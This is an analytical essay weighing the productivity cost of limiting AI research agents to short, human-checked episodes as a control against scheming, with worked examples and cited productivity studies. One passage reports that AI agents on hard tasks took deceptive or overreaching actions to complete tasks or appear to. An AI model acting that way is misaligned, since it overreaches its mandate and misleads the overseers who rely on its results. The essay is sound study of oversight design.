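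Attempts that fail their checks also take human time, so b and v have to include it. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reports that AI agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If a group with that success rate started over after every failure, it would brief and check about 2.2 attempts for each one it accepted.

If short episodes can produce only a share s of the value that long runs produce, a group under the limit gets

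s × W(short) / W(long)

of the output it would otherwise have had. The *break-even share* is the value of s at which this ratio equals 1. A group might still accept a lower ratio as the price of reducing the risk of scheming, which W does not count.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are all assumptions. A long run takes an hour to brief and its result takes ten hours to check, and 20 percent of the results that pass are wrong. The group could instead get a result of the same size by combining six short episodes. Each episode would take an hour to brief and join to the others and 40 minutes to check, and only 10 percent of the combined results would be wrong. D is 1, and short episodes can produce 70 percent of the value.

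With checks and errors included, the limit does not reduce this group's output. W is 0.6/11, or 0.055, for long runs and 0.8/10, or 0.080, for short episodes, so short episodes produce 1.47 times as much per hour. Short episodes can't do 30 percent of the work, but 70 percent of 1.47 is still 1.03 times the output of long runs. Counting only briefing hours would give an apparent loss of 88 percent, because six hours of briefing yield six results from long runs but one from short episodes, and the same 30 percent of the work is lost.

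Most of the improvement comes from fewer errors. The six hours saved on checking are only slightly more than the five extra hours of briefing and joining, so the total falls only from 11 hours to 10. If as many wrong results got through with short episodes as with long runs, the ratio would be 0.77, and the break-even share would rise from 68 to 91 percent. This reliance on fewer errors is a weak point in the case for short episodes, because the code review studies suggest that length alone has only a modest effect on how many errors people miss.

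The result also depends heavily on how much research fits into short episodes. If these episodes can produce only 40 percent of the value, the ratio falls to 0.59, and the group loses about two fifths of its output despite the better checks.

Now suppose a program does most of the checking. People spend two hours checking the result of a long run and one hour checking the same result from short episodes. In both cases, 5 percent of accepted results are wrong.

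| Way of working | Briefing and joining (b) | Checking (v) | Wrong results (q) | Net output per hour (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs, people check | 1 | 10 | 20% | 0.055 |
| Short episodes, people check | 6 | 4 | 10% | 0.080 |
| Long runs, programs check | 1 | 2 | 5% | 0.300 |
| Short episodes, programs check | 6 | 1 | 5% | 0.129 |

When programs do the checking and s is 70 percent, the ratio is 0.30. The break-even share is 233 percent, so short episodes cannot match the output of long runs. Even if short episodes could do all of the research, they would produce 43 percent as much as long runs, because briefing and joining take up six of their seven hours.

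The assumed 5 percent may be too generous to long runs, because the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June also says that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. But long runs keep their advantage even at a considerably higher error rate. If 5 percent of the short episodes' results are still wrong, the group breaks even at a 70 percent share only when more than a third of the accepted long-run results are wrong.

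### How much harm a wrong result does

When people do the checking, the break-even share depends strongly on D:

| Harm of a wrong result (D) | W, long runs | W, short episodes | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.080 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.070 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.060 | 30% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.050 | 0% |

Net output is positive only while D is less than (1 − q)/q. Long runs therefore do more harm than good once D exceeds 4, and short episodes do so once it exceeds 9. In the example with machine checks, D doesn't affect the comparison until it reaches 19, because long runs and short episodes have the same share of wrong results.

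D depends on how people use a result. If a false finding from the honesty experiment misleads one colleague for a week, D might be 1 or 2. If it goes into a safety assessment and helps persuade a company to deploy a dangerous model, which is the outcome Bowkis and colleagues fear, D could be so large that neither way of working has positive net output at these error rates. For such findings, cutting the work into shorter pieces would not be enough, and the group would have to check them much more thoroughly or not rely on them.

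### Moving hours to other work

The calculation so far assumes that the hours people used to spend on research that doesn't fit into short episodes are wasted. In practice the group would spend them on more short episodes, though these would probably be worth less than the first ones, since the group presumably chose its best questions first. If an hour moved in this way yields half as much net output as other hours spent on short episodes, the ratio rises from 0.59 to 1.03 with human checks and a share of 40 percent, but only from 0.30 to 0.36 with machine checks and a share of 70 percent.

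METR (2026) gives an example that helps show when moving hours works. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, so the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests in a day. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, the AI has raised it by 41 percent.

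If the AI were taken away again, an engineer who insisted on two pull requests for every document would lose a third of the day's value, and one who went back to four of each would lose 29 percent. Rearranging the day helps only a little because the engineer needs both kinds of work. With this measure of value, someone who couldn't write documents would produce nothing, however many pull requests they wrote. A research group could be in a similar position if it had to give up searching for the hypotheses that its short episodes were supposed to test.

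On the other hand, some of what a group gives up may not be worth much. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs and that would once have taken too long. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. So a group that measures its loss by counting the tasks it can no longer do will probably overestimate it.

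### Productivity after review and repair

Studies of AI's effect on productivity give some idea of realistic values for b and v, but they compare AI with no AI, or one model with another, rather than short episodes with long runs.

The best-known study is a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), and the developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points on average. The trial is too old to show what AI can do now, but the developers' misjudgement is a warning to any group that would estimate b and v from memory.

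Part of the explanation may be the time people spend repairing the AI's work. METR's *Research Update* tested an early-2025 AI agent on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the 15 changes METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had originally taken people. This repair time also counts as human hours in the formula.

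When OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, estimates the time AI saves, it includes the time an expert needs to review the AI's attempt and to redo the task if the attempt isn't good enough. Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours, a review takes one, and half of the attempts are good enough. The expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 10, or six hours, so AI saves four hours on average, compared with nine when its attempt is good enough.

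In August 2025, METR began repeating its trial with newer tools, and the results cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (range: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less (range: 15 percent less to 9 percent more). The true saving is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable.

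A trial that randomly assigned research projects to short episodes or long runs might well have the same problem, since researchers could hold back the projects they least wanted to split up. The hours each project took would also be hard to measure. Some developers in METR's second trial had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while the AI was running.

METR has since given all participants the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster, and METR counted only their active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study was a pilot, and it used a task where a program can measure success, but it measured active human time, which is the unit that b and v require.

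In ordinary companies, reviewing code takes up some of the time that AI saves in writing it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

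The results are similar for scientists. *AI in Science*, a report from Google and MIT (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), found that scientists believed AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports from the same survey of 637 scientists that, of those who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking the AI's output. Forty-six percent spent more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users, and the hours are the scientists' own estimates.

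In Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), *Science at the Frontier*, 1,819 academic scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. This figure captures only part of their checking, since they may also have checked output outside the conversation.

### What nobody seems to have measured

None of these studies supplies the formula's values for alignment research. The missing quantities are:

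- the hours of briefing and joining that a finding takes when a group produces it in short episodes;
- the share of accepted findings that are wrong when groups do the same research in short episodes and in long runs;
- the harm that a wrong finding does before someone corrects it;
- the share of valuable research that fits into short episodes.

Tests of what AI can do by itself can't fill these gaps. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) points out that estimating a research speedup from an AI's ability requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand. An AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer.

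A direct comparison is possible, though. Two teams could work on the same list of questions, one using short episodes and the other long runs, and record their active hours as METR's participants did. A few months later, outside reviewers could audit a random sample of the findings each team had accepted. The audit would need to be fairly large. With 100 findings from each team, the difference between 20 and 10 percent wrong would be only about twice its standard error, and the worked example shows that a difference of this size can determine whether the limit leaves the group worse off. Smaller differences would be hard to distinguish from chance.

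### When AIs do the checking

Human hours may not stay scarce enough to be the right unit. If AIs eventually check each other's work reliably, people will no longer need to read it, and a measure based on human time will leave out the most important losses.

A planning exercise at METR suggests that people's time will stay scarce for a while. Three researchers spent two hours imagining two working days with AIs that could do tasks that take a person about 200 hours (Kwa, 2026). Most estimated that they would get three to five times as much done as with the AIs of February 2026. They expected to spend their time understanding results, or checking them when a task was near the limit of the AIs' ability. In Kwa's sketch of a future six-week project, AI agents work for about eight hours, and most of the remaining time goes to experiments and reviews. Tom Cunningham, one of the participants, also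 expected human feedback to delay the work, but thought that AIs could reduce the delay by predicting reviewers' comments before the reviewers saw a draft.

The exercise was a game and its numbers are guesses, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes something similar in a company that already uses AI agents heavily. People there still choose priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects other bottlenecks to keep research as a whole from speeding up as much as coding and experiments have.

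If AIs take over the checking, the limit on episode length causes a larger loss of output. As v approaches zero for both ways of working, with equal error rates, only briefing and joining are left. In the worked example, the ratio then falls to 0.7 × 1/6, or 0.12. The estimate of an 88 percent loss, which was wrong when people did the checking, would then be correct.

AIs can't take over the briefing in the same way, because the limit requires a person to decide what passes from one episode to the next, but they could draft briefs for a person to read and approve. If this cut briefing and joining from six hours to two, the ratio with machine checks would rise from 0.30 to 0.70.

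The objection is weaker for fuzzy tasks. If a group relies on an AI's judgement for these tasks, v will fall, but q may rise without anyone noticing. The group should count those hours as saved only if it has independent evidence that the AI's judgements are good.

Computing power may also become scarcer than people's time. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At such prices a group might prefer to measure net output per dollar, and the best episode length under the checkpoint law would then be shorter.

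### More results or better checks

A group that saves time on checks might use it to produce more results instead of checking them better. In the worked example, short episodes cut checking from ten hours to four and halve the share of wrong results. If the group then cuts checking to two hours per result to go faster still, the share of wrong results goes back up to 20 percent. The group accepts 25 percent more results per hour, but its net output falls by 6 percent with D at 1 and by 58 percent with D at 3.

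If D is 0, however, net output rises by 11 percent, so a group that doesn't bear the harm of its own mistakes has a reason to hurry. The group gets credit for its output straight away, while other teams may be the ones who build on its false findings, perhaps a year later. The scientists in the Google and MIT survey put most of the time they saved into more research, and their growing backlogs suggest that many already have more ideas than they can test. Some of that research may well have been better checking, but the survey gives little reason to assume that saved time goes to checking by default.

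Shorter episodes don't remove this temptation, and they make it easy to skimp, since a reviewer can rush one small check without feeling that much depends on it. A group could set a minimum checking time for each kind of result before it adopts the limit, and have someone from another team audit a random sample of the results it accepts. The audit takes human hours, which count towards v, but the group needs it to know its own q.
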